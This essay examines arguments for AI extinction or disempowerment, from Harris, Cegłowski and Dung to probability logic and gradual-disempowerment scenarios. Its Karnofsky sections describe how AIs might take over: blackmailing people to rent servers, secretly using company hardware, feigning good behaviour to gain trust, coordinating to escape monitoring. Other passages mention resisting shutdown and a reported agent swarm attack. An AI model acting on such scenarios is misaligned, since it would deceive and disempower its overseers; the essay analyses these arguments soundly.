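# Arguments for extreme AI outcomes from modest premises

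## What an argument from modest premises looks like

An argument from modest premises starts with assumptions that most listeners would grant and ends with a conclusion that most would resist. In the debate over artificial intelligence, the conclusion is usually that AI will drive humanity extinct, that people will permanently lose control to machines, or that AI capability will grow far beyond any precedent. The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris, in the TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), gave a compact example. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible (an AI system that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) must, he told the audience, find something wrong with one of three assumptions:

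1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems.
2. People will go on improving their intelligent machines.
3. Humans do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

Harris briefly defends each premise. The brain is made of atoms and thinks flexibly across many subjects, so matter can think this way. Intelligence is so valuable, for curing Alzheimer's disease or understanding economies, that only something like a nuclear war or an asteroid impact would make people stop pursuing it. The mathematician John von Neumann was about as intelligent as anyone has ever been, but much greater intelligence is very probably possible.

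He then assumes even less, saying that "the rate of progress doesn't matter" because any progress at all will get there in the end. He doesn't need exponential growth or Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A listener who thinks the field is overhyped can still agree that computers will be better in a century than they are now. Yet by the end of the talk, anyone who has agreed must admit that "we are in the process of building some sort of god".

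Ten years later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used the same form in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He wrote that his argument "requires nothing more complicated".

By late 2026 the dispute over extinction from AI had spread well beyond specialists. Green (2026) announced in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that 42 mathematicians had written to the society's president. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote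 *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) because he did not know the answer. Many people following the dispute are in the same position, and have little besides the arguments themselves to judge by.

### The vocabulary

A premise is a claim that an argument starts from. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose someone argues that the club will cancel Saturday's match if it rains, that it will rain, and that the club will therefore cancel the match. This argument is valid even if it doesn't rain, but it is sound only if it does rain and the club cancels the match when that happens.

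Usually nobody is certain that it will rain. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability, say 0.5 for rain. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim if another is true, say 0.8 for a cancellation if it rains. Multiplying the two gives 0.4, the probability that it rains and the club cancels. If the club also has a 0.1 chance of cancelling on a dry day, the total probability of a cancellation is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45. The reasoning is as valid as before, but someone with these credences would not be justified in announcing that the match is off.

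An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A permanent loss of control to machines could count even if people survived it.

### Cegłowski's six premises

Four months after Harris spoke, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb and put the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). Its target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. Cegłowski thinks clever people are too easily persuaded by this sort of case, and he wanted to vaccinate his audience against it, so he first laid it out in a form that was easy to swallow. Bostrom, he said, argues that an intelligence explosion (rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems) is dangerous and inevitable given "a set of modest assumptions". Cegłowski counts six:

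1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, and with enough knowledge engineers could reproduce its workings in electronics.
3. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can in principle still become smaller and faster, by several factors of ten.
5. An artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics, and could redesign itself without then spending years relearning everything.
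6. Whatever goals an AI had, it would want to become a better AI, and so would redesign itself over and over.

Some of these premises are much easier to accept than others. Nobody disputes that minds exist. A few people would dispute that ordinary physics accounts for them, and Cegłowski mentions the physicist Roger Penrose and religious believers in a soul. The premise about possible minds sounds just as safe, but Cegłowski says the ceiling might be twice human intelligence or sixty thousand times, and the premise would be true either way. A world with machines twice as clever as people might be strange, but "some sort of god" would be a poor description of those machines.

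The claims about speed and self-improvement are much bolder than the others on the list, though they are stated just as casually. Cegłowski himself attacks both. He argues that a young mind has to learn from the world and from other people, so the pace of the world limits how fast it can develop. He also doubts that an intelligent mind would necessarily want to improve itself, and gives the example of a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*.

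*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, answers him point by point. It argues that a person who discovers a better kind of neuron cannot install it, while a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can patch itself and restart. Events have gone against Cegłowski, at least on self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This differs slightly from the sixth premise, because the motive comes from the companies. The AI doesn't need to be ambitious, so the roommate objection doesn't apply.

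### The steps that neither list contains

Disaster does not follow from Cegłowski's premises as they stand, although he tells his audience, "If you accept all these premises, what you get is disaster!" *AI Survival Stories* (2026), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives the argument two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Nearly everything on both lists supports the first premise. In *Sam Harris TED Talk* (2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, Tucker Davey correctly describes Harris's three assumptions as what one must accept to see superintelligence as inevitable. Even that conclusion assumes that the improvements will not level off below human level. Getting from superintelligence to catastrophe takes at least four further steps.

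The AI's goals have to clash with human interests. Harris says this, but earlier in the talk and outside his list. He worries that a machine could be so competent that "the slightest divergence" between its goals and ours could destroy us, and he compares people to ants on a building site, which the builders kill without hating them. Cegłowski comes closest to stating this premise in a parenthesis to his sixth, where he allows that an AI's goals "could be very weird". He adds that the machines in these stories are "evil by default" only after he has concluded that disaster follows.

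The AI then has to act on those goals in ways that bring it into conflict with people. *It's not Intelligence*, a Conscious Entities blog post on Harris's talk, objects that a machine would need desires, plans and intentions to take over, and that fast computation does not provide them. If a machine can be fast without having intentions, people could use such machines to defend themselves against any that had them. MIRI argues for conflict from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including power. A system with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. This is a serious answer, but it assumes that the system pursues goals, which the blog post doubts.

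The AI also needs the means to act. In Cegłowski's version of the argument, a single sentence after the last premise says that the AI talks people into giving it factories, custom DNA or an internet connection. He objects that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not talk a cat into a cat carrier. MIRI replies that people are far easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats are, and that an internet connection is enough for most of this. MIRI's reply is stronger, since much ordinary business is already done through text and payments alone, but being able to hire a freelancer does not show that an AI could defeat every government.

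Finally, people have to fail to stop it, and the damage has to be total or permanent. Neither list has a premise about these conditions. Harris offers a rhetorical question instead, asking how we could understand such a mind, "much less constrain" it.

Longer treatments do argue for these steps. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives separate reasons for thinking that AI systems might seek power, that they might obtain it, and that this could end in catastrophe. Bostrom's book also has chapters on these steps, so Cegłowski himself introduced some of the gaps in his list. A missing step may well be true. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. No one was hurt and the economic damage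 was minimal. The incident is real evidence on the steps about goals and conflict, but very little evidence on whether people would fail to stop a more capable system.

### Four ways to make a premise modest

Speakers have several ways of making a premise easy to grant, and each way affects the conclusion differently.

One is to claim very little. When Harris says that people will keep improving their machines, at whatever speed, someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 can both nod. The price is that the conclusion inherits the vagueness. Nothing in the assumption favours the nearer date, and a listener who leaves the talk in a hurry has got the hurry from somewhere else. (Harris offers one separate reason for it: nobody knows how long it would take to learn to build such a machine safely.)

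Another way to make a premise easier to accept is to hedge it with a probability. Harris's third assumption, as he spoke it, ends with the word "likely". The conclusion should then be hedged too, just as a credence of 0.5 in rain carries through to the match. In his closing lines, Harris says that the horizon of cognition "very likely" exceeds what we know, but he concludes without a hedge that "we have to admit" what we are building. Davey's numbered version omits the hedge from the premise as well.

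A speaker can also make a premise modest by assuming a low value for some quantity. Harris asks his audience to imagine a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He says electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so the machine should think a million times faster than its makers. In one week it would do a million weeks of work, or a little over 19,000 years, which Harris rounds to 20,000. His assumption about the machine's intelligence is cautious, but the size of the result comes entirely from its speed, and a million is not a low estimate. The argument also assumes that thinking speeds up in proportion to the circuits. Conscious Entities calls that begging the question, and points out that people who have used word processors for twenty years still find themselves waiting on computers vastly more powerful than their first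 ones. With a tenfold speed-up, the same team would do ten weeks' work in a week, which any company would want but few people would find frightening.

Last, an argument can leave out a disputed assumption. Harris says that machines could treat us as we treat ants "whether they're conscious or not", which avoids a debate about machine consciousness. MIRI does the same with dates. When Cegłowski objects that the AI of 2016 offers no obvious route to self-improvement, MIRI answers that one can think it important to work on the problem now without thinking that smarter-than-human machines are imminent. Done properly, this makes an argument stronger, because one less thing could turn out false.

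But a speaker can stop mentioning an assumption and still rely on it. A reader can check by supposing the assumption is false and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If machines never become conscious, the ant comparison still holds, because an unconscious machine pouring concrete would flatten the nest just the same. If machines never come to pursue goals of their own, people who meant harm might still do great harm with them, but the comparison would no longer apply, because it depends on a builder with its own goal.

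## How much a set of weak premises can prove

Anyone who is confident enough of a valid argument's premises must also be fairly confident of its conclusion. This doesn't hold for an argument with a missing step, however certain its premises are. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1995) illustrates the difference with two examples in *The Logic of Uncertainty*. Suppose someone thinks it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. They must then think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. Now suppose the three play one another at tennis, and the same person thinks it 90% likely that Mary will beat John and 80% likely that John will beat Sue. These estimates set no minimum probability for Mary beating Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if both predictions came true.

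Cegłowski's six premises, like the tennis results, set no minimum probability for disaster. Someone could be certain of all six and still consistently give disaster a probability of zero, by denying that an AI's goals would clash with human interests. Adding the missing steps as premises would repair the argument, but each would add some doubt, and the minimum probability would depend on how those doubts add up.

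### Adding up the doubts

In a valid argument, the premises entail the conclusion, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises taken together. For example, a shape is at least as likely to have four sides as to be square. Edgington uses a matchbox one unit long to work out the probability that two premises are both true. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 units long, lie lengthwise in the box. Their lengths represent the probabilities of the premises, and their overlap represents the probability that both are true. The matches have a total length of 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. They cannot overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match.

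The same reasoning works for any number of premises. Call the probability that a premise is false its uncertainty. Unless the premises are all true, at least one of them is false, and the probability of that cannot exceed the sum of their uncertainties. So for *n* premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ probability that all are true ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

If the left-hand side is negative, the minimum is zero. This minimum implies that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can never exceed the summed uncertainties of its premises. Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with recognising this first.

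If five premises each have a 90% probability of being true, the probability that all five are true lies between 50% and 90%, depending on how the premises are related. It is 90% if they are either all true or all false. It is 50% if at most one of them can be false, because their 10% chances of being false then add up to 50%. If the premises are independent, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

The maximum of 90% applies to the premises, not to the conclusion, which might be true for some other reason. The argument establishes only the minimum for the conclusion.

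| Number of premises | Credence in each | Minimum for all together | If independent | Maximum for all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |

If each premise has a credence of 90%, the probability that all of them are true has a possible range of ten percentage points for two premises, forty for five and ninety for ten. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter study how more premises lead to a less precise conclusion.

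Twenty premises that are each 95% probable don't guarantee the conclusion any minimum probability, because twenty doubts of 5% sum to 100%. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, point to a theorem that the worst case, in which the conclusion's probability is zero, is always logically possible if the argument needs every one of its premises. A lottery with a million tickets and one winner is a real example. For each ticket, the claim "this ticket won't win" is almost certain, but together these claims entail that no ticket will win, which is false.

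Independence would rule out such cases, but logic cannot establish it. Adams and Levine call it an inductive assumption, meaning that it needs evidence from the world. In arguments about AI, one mistake could easily affect several premises. Someone who overestimates what computers can do might be wrong both about when powerful AI will arrive and about how easily it could defeat people. Shared mistakes like this make it more likely that all the premises are true than it would be if they were independent, as the shared car does for the committee.

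A long argument can also be strong because it doesn't need all its premises, unlike an argument in which every premise is necessary. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer, so its guaranteed minimum probability is zero. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats doesn't depend on any particular answer. It can be false only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong, and on average only about six are. If 30 or more were wrong over 21% of the time, the average would be higher. The conclusion is therefore at least 79% probable, even if the errors aren't independent.

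### Accepting each premise and accepting them all

An author checks every claim in her book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. This is reasonable, even though she seems to contradict herself. If the book contains 300 claims, each 99% likely to be true, and the errors are independent, the probability that all the claims are true is about 5%.

Edgington uses this puzzle, the preface paradox, to argue that belief comes in degrees. People ordinarily feel free to combine two beliefs into one. Doing this once lowers certainty only slightly, but doing it hundreds of times can remove nearly all of it. If people either believe something or don't, it is hard to explain why the first combination is harmless and the whole series isn't.

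Suppose a speaker presents five premises one at a time, and a listener accepts any premise that seems at least 80% likely. If each premise is exactly 80% likely, the probability that all five are true could be as low as zero, and it is 33% if they are independent. The listener can accept every premise, understand that the argument is valid, and still think the conclusion is probably false, because accepting each premise separately is not the same as accepting that all five are true.

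Premises that entail a conclusion also can't be more probable together than the conclusion is, however modest each one seems. Someone who gives human extinction from AI a credence of 2%, and who agrees that a set of twenty premises entails it, can give at most 2% to all twenty being true. The same person can consistently give each premise 95%.

### Weaker premises that do the same work

Replacing a premise with a weaker one that still supports the conclusion can raise the conclusion's minimum probability. Suppose a surveyor argues that a lorry is too heavy for a bridge because the lorry weighs between 14 and 16 tonnes and the bridge can bear no more than 10. If she is 60% sure of the weight and 95% sure of the bridge's limit, the minimum probability of her conclusion is 55%. But her conclusion follows as long as the lorry weighs more than 10 tonnes, and she may be 95% sure of that. With this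 weaker premise, the minimum rises to 90%.

This is reasoning *a fortiori*, "with stronger reason": if a lorry of just over ten tonnes is too heavy, a lorry of 15 tonnes certainly is. The surveyor has learned nothing new about the lorry, but she no longer relies on a claim that the argument never needed. She can't weaken the premise indefinitely, though. She may be almost certain that the lorry weighs more than eight tonnes, but that doesn't entail that it is too heavy, so with this premise the minimum falls to zero.

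In a chain of premises, weakening one can move the doubt to another. Suppose someone argues that if it rains, the pitch will flood, and that if the pitch floods, the club will cancel the match. Rain doesn't always flood a pitch, so the speaker replaces "flood" with "get wet" in both premises. Rain will almost certainly make the pitch wet, but a wet pitch is much less likely than a flooded one to make the club cancel.

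### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, set out a chain of this kind, explicitly enough for critics to say which link they reject. Its conclusion is that by 2100 humanity will permanently lose the ability to determine its own future, most likely by going extinct. Slightly shortened, the premises are:

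1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that its goals will differ from those its designers wanted it to have.
4. If someone builds misaligned AI with this capability, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such AI tries, it will succeed by 2100.

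Dung supports the forecast about capability by pointing out that language models improve as developers make them larger. Dung also argues that companies and governments have strong incentives to build the most powerful AI they can, and that many groups will be able to do it as the cost falls. On Dung's account, aligning an AI is hard, a single failure would be enough, and power is useful for almost any goal. The date is a compromise. Dung says a later one would make the argument more plausible and an earlier one would make its conclusion more radical. Moving the date is not *a fortiori* reasoning, because it changes the conclusion as well as the premises.

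Dung invites readers to supply their own probabilities. Because the argument is valid, disempowerment is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. Dung uses "capable" to mean that the AI would succeed if it tried, so the premise about success is true almost by definition. That leaves four premises open to real doubt, and a reader who is 90% sure of each must put the probability of disempowerment by 2100 at 60% or more. The reader can instead judge each conditional premise on the assumption that the one before it holds, as stage-by-stage estimates of the risk do. The probabilities then multiply, whether or not the premises are independent, so four premises at 90% give 66% and four at 70% give 24%.

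In a later commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, Dung warned that any one argument for catastrophe tends to underestimate the risk, because a catastrophe could happen in another way, such as through people misusing AI. If a reader's figures for the premises multiply to 5%, then 5% is a lower bound on the risk rather than an estimate of it. The bound is also only as reliable as those figures, so a reader who gets 66% has not shown that the risk is at least that high.

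The definition of "capable" also shifts doubt from one premise to another. It makes the premise about success almost trivial, but the premise that humanity will be able to build capable AI now depends on whether an AI could defeat humanity at all. The definition of "misaligned" is broad, which shifts doubt in the other direction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that an AI could be misaligned merely by placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It would hardly be surprising if some AI were misaligned to that degree, but the next premise then has to get from misalignment, however slight, to an attempt to disempower humanity.

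Thorstad argues that the usefulness of power is not enough to justify this step. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if able to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful and still not want to disempower humanity to get it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends Dung's step by arguing that disempowering humanity would bring very large benefits and that a sufficiently superior AI could do it easily and so without giving up much.

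The reply works for an AI that doesn't care about people at all. But an AI that cares about them somewhat, and a little too much about green tea, would be destroying something it values, even if doing so were easy. Dung partly conceded this in a forum discussion of the paper, writing that a unified, powerful agent with no concern for human freedom and welfare would plausibly try to take control, but that without full misalignment or coordination the outcome is hard to predict.

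Dung's premise needs only one such AI among all those built by 2100, which helps the argument considerably. But "some AI will care nothing for human welfare" is a much stronger claim than "some AI will be misaligned", and it needs its own evidence. Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow to argue more generally that showing AIs would seek power dangerously requires substantial assumptions about what those AIs are like and what motivates them.

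### Rejecting a premise without knowing which

Many people think disempowerment by 2100 is very unlikely, and they can use that belief to argue against Dung's premises. Because the argument is valid, at least one premise must be false if the conclusion is false. Philosophers associate this move with G. E. Moore, who used it in the first half of the twentieth century against colleagues who denied that time or the external world is real. Lycan reconstructs it in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*. If time is unreal, Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. But Moore remembers that he did, and he is surer of this than of any abstract principle about time. He concludes that the argument against time has a false premise. He doesn't have to say which one, and Lycan adds that he doesn't even have to know what the premises are.

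On Lycan's account, a valid argument is "no more than an invitation to compare plausibility". It shows that a certain combination of beliefs is inconsistent, and people must decide which of them to give up. Suppose a reader of Dung's paper gives 90% to each of the four disputed premises, each on the supposition that the one before it holds, but only 2% to disempowerment. These figures are inconsistent. If the reader keeps the 2% and lowers the other four equally, each can be no more than about 38%. Reductions that large require reasons for expecting humanity to stay in charge that outweigh much of the evidence for the premises.

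Moore had such reasons for believing that he had eaten breakfast. He clearly remembered eating it, and Lycan says nobody had offered any evidence for the opposing principle. Lycan accepts that evidence can overturn common sense, as it did when explorers and astronomers showed that the earth is neither flat nor motionless. Much of Dung's support is evidence of this sort, such as measurements of how models improve and examples of training that produced the wrong goals. The belief that people will still run the world in 2100 also fails Lycan's requirement that a common-sense proposition be about something that someone noted at a particular time and place, because it is a forecast. A person with good independent grounds for the forecast can still make the reversal, but it is harder to justify than Moore's was.

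Rejecting an argument's conclusion begs the question when the grounds for rejecting it are what the argument challenges. Lycan quotes an example from the philosopher Barry Stroud, in which an apprentice detective investigates a murder in a country house. The duke's secretary gives him a list of everyone who was there, and he eliminates every name except the butler's. When the master detective points out that someone might be missing from the list, the apprentice can't reply that it must be complete because he knows the butler did it, since that knowledge depends on the list. Stroud thinks Moore makes the same mistake. Lycan disagrees, because the apprentice made a mistake anyone can recognise when he trusted a suspect's list, and Moore made no such mistake in believing that he has hands.

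The same test works for AI. Suppose someone is confident that people will keep control of AI because they have always kept control of their machines. Dung argues that future machines will differ from past ones in exactly the respects that made control possible, so rejecting the argument because of that record repeats the apprentice's mistake. Confidence based on how present-day AI systems behave under pressure is better supported, but only to the extent that those systems resemble the ones Dung has in mind.

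A reversal can also be reasonable without persuading anyone. In *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore ?*, Pryor defends Moore's reasoning as a way to justify a belief but thinks it is weak at winning over an opponent. A reader with good grounds for thinking disempowerment unlikely may be entitled to reject Dung's argument as a whole, but saying so gives Dung no specific objection to answer. Lycan defends the bare reversal but still thinks it better to go on to ask which premise to deny and why. Thorstad does this when he disputes the step from misalignment to the pursuit of power, and proponents can answer him with evidence about how far real systems' goals stray from what their makers wanted.

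## Leaving out superintelligence or sudden takeover

People who reject arguments like Dung's often doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence or that an AI would ever make a bid for power. One response is to drop the disputed assumption and try to reach the same conclusion without it, so that the objection no longer applies.

Whether the new argument assumes less depends on the premise that replaces the old one. The surveyor's weaker premise about the lorry followed from her original one, so anyone who accepted the original had to accept the replacement. Many replacements don't follow from the original premise. Someone could then believe the original and still doubt the replacement, which gives the argument a new weak point that may be more or less serious than the old one.

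### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, makes an argument that doesn't assume superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines AIs that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, but are not drastically smarter than people. He claims that these AIs could still kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity if they tried, because there could be so many of them.

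Developers train a system once, at great expense, and can then run many copies of it on the same hardware. Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and counts computation in operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs:

1. Training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The computation that went into training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
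4. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years, enough for 300 million copies to run for a year each.

That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky chose figures that fit an early arrival, around 2036, and notes that a later one would make the number larger.

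The result depends on the ratio between the computation needed to train the AI and the computation needed to run a copy. If training took only 10²⁶ operations and running a copy took as much computation as before, the same calculation would give about 30,000 copies. The argument could still hold, because a company that could train an AI with so little computation might own far more hardware than the training used. But the number of copies is what makes the scenario frightening, much as speed did in Harris's. Someone who thinks training human-level AI will take an enormous amount of computation should therefore expect a larger population of AIs once it arrives.

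The copies could also multiply by doing well-paid work, such as writing software or trading on markets, and renting more hardware with the earnings. They could look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly bring their number into the billions.

AIs couldn't win a war by numbers alone, because people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky describes in an appendix how AIs might overcome this. In his scenario, people use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and may let them operate robots and weapons. The AIs mostly behave well and wait, like a discontented population before a revolution. Meanwhile, some of them acquire a "headquarters", which is property where they can run servers without anyone shutting them down. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting it for them, or use a company's own servers while appearing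 to do the company's work. From there they make money, develop weapons and break into other computers, until governments hesitate to attack them, just as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today. AIs elsewhere then join in, and people lose control of the machines they would have used to fight back.

He argues that keeping AI scarce wouldn't remove the danger. A single AI that broke into enough servers to make a few copies of itself could recruit allies, earn money and build up a population of AIs.

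The argument supports Dung's premise that humanity will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity. Anyone who rejected that premise only because they don't expect superintelligence needs another reason to reject it.

### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky instead explicitly assumes that people keep building AIs that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and he leaves the question of why the AIs would do this to later posts. He argues that if human-level AIs attacked together, they could win. He then goes further and concludes that anyone who accepts that claim should already be worried, and should ask why AI *wouldn't* be dangerous.

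But other groups could also overpower everyone else if they acted together. People under forty, for example, number in the billions and fill most of the ranks of the world's armies. Few people worry about this, because people under forty have no common plan and many of them care about their parents. AI may well be more dangerous, since copies of a single system would resemble one another far more than people do. Still, someone has to argue that this resemblance would give the copies a common plan, and the premise that AI has human-level ability doesn't support that claim.

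In a footnote, Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could coordinate by emailing each other. Email would let them make plans, but it wouldn't give them a reason to adopt the same one. Coordination is also harder to defend without assuming superintelligence, because a superintelligence might plot alone, while hundreds of millions of human-level AIs would have to keep a secret from the people monitoring them, and any one of them might give it away.

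Karnofsky has since discussed this difficulty in an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be problems of coordination, for instance between AIs at different companies. He still thought that humanity would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. The attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which alarmed Amodei, is evidence that many AIs can follow a harmful course together. But those agents all came from one company, so the attack is weak evidence about whether rival companies' AIs would cooperate.

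People might also have AIs on their side. In 2022, Karnofsky considered the objection that many companies and governments would own AI, so none could overpower the rest. He replied that the relevant comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. That comparison counts every AI as an enemy. If nine in ten worked faithfully for people, his 300 million copies would include 270 million defenders and 30 million attackers. By 2025 he saw this possibility as a source of hope. He told 80,000 Hours that responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones, and that historically the side with 90% of the resources has usually won.

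He is most convincing on how an AI could get physical resources, because so much of what an army needs is for sale online. In the interview he added a simpler route. An AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong and be as helpful and honest as possible while people put it in charge of more and more, in which case it wouldn't need a secret headquarters. If this is right, years of good behaviour are weak evidence of safety, since an AI with a hidden plot would behave just as well. Good behaviour isn't evidence of such a plot either, so the case for one would have to rest on something else, such as how developers train these systems or what researchers find when they examine the internal workings.

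### Institutions that no longer need people

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) drops more assumptions than Karnofsky does. Its scenario, gradual disempowerment, requires neither a sudden jump in AI capabilities nor an AI that schemes to take power. AI improves step by step, people hand work over to it because it does the work better or more cheaply, and humans gradually lose influence until they can't regain it.

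In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit condensed the argument. He wrote that economies, states and cultures serve human interests, to the extent that they do, mostly because people are extremely useful to them. He expects these systems to serve people less when human thinking stops being useful.

Firms pay workers because they need their labor. Workers spend their wages, which gives other firms a reason to make what workers want. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and firms have less reason to make things for people with nothing to spend. People also lose their part in deciding what to produce as firms hand those decisions to AI.

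The argument about culture is that AI could take over from people in making most of the songs, news and ideas that people live by, and could tailor some of them to exploit human weaknesses. Until now, a way of life that stopped its followers from working, or killed them, has tended to die out. With AI, a belief that ruined people's lives could keep spreading because it would no longer harm the economy.

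States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because those states needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from AI weapons could ignore a general strike.

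These changes would also reinforce one another. Whoever gains economic power can use it to shape laws and public opinion in ways that bring them more economic power.

Each step sounds mild, and Kulveit's summary is hedged. But if usefulness is only *most* of the reason institutions serve people, removing it leaves the other reasons in place. People would still own property, vote, go to court and care about one another. Institutions would serve people less well, but people would be disempowered only if the remaining reasons were too weak to prevent it. Rich countries already spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need. A defender can answer that workers protect pensioners because they expect to grow old themselves, and that there has never been a country where everyone was retired.

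*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for people to notice the drift and correct it. If that assumption is wrong, AI would have less to spoil in government, but people would also be less able to resist.

### Owners, voters and advisers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson discussed the economy, culture and the state in turn, and several defenders of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments.

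On the economy, Davidson argues that people who earn no wages can still own companies and machines. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition between easily made copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over at more than 50%. Davidson accepts that a small fraction of people might own nearly everything, but those owners would still be human and would influence what AIs produce as the customers for culture.

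Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on the state. Another defender gave the good answer that someone who loses their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Kulveit also doubted that receiving money means controlling it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects Britain's taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has any real say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

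One commenter thought the example of the English kings worked against the paper's argument. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament, and later kings gave up their remaining powers with those precedents in mind. If AI followed the same course, it would seize some countries by force and the others would then surrender, which is close to the sudden takeover that the paper tried to leave out.

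People don't have to be useful to vote, as they do to earn a wage, and Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. But a government that ignores an election normally has to fear strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient soldiers, and AI could remove all of these threats. Duvenaud expects that people living on a state income would become something like full-time activists, since pleading with the government would be their only way to get ahead. Davidson largely grants that states would have less incentive to look after their citizens. He thinks a few officials, executives and owners would end up ruling.

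He then asks how those few could lose power. If developers have learned to make AI do what its users want, the people at the top could ask truthful, superhumanly capable AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to strike a deal. Kulveit answered that the heads of large institutions are often closer to servants than masters. If a government's AIs served the state as an institution, its leaders might only sign what the AIs put before them. If the AIs served the president personally, that would be a dictatorship, which both the state and the public would fight. A co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly give power away, accepting a hundred years of wealth and influence in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and that once some did, others would feel pressure to follow.

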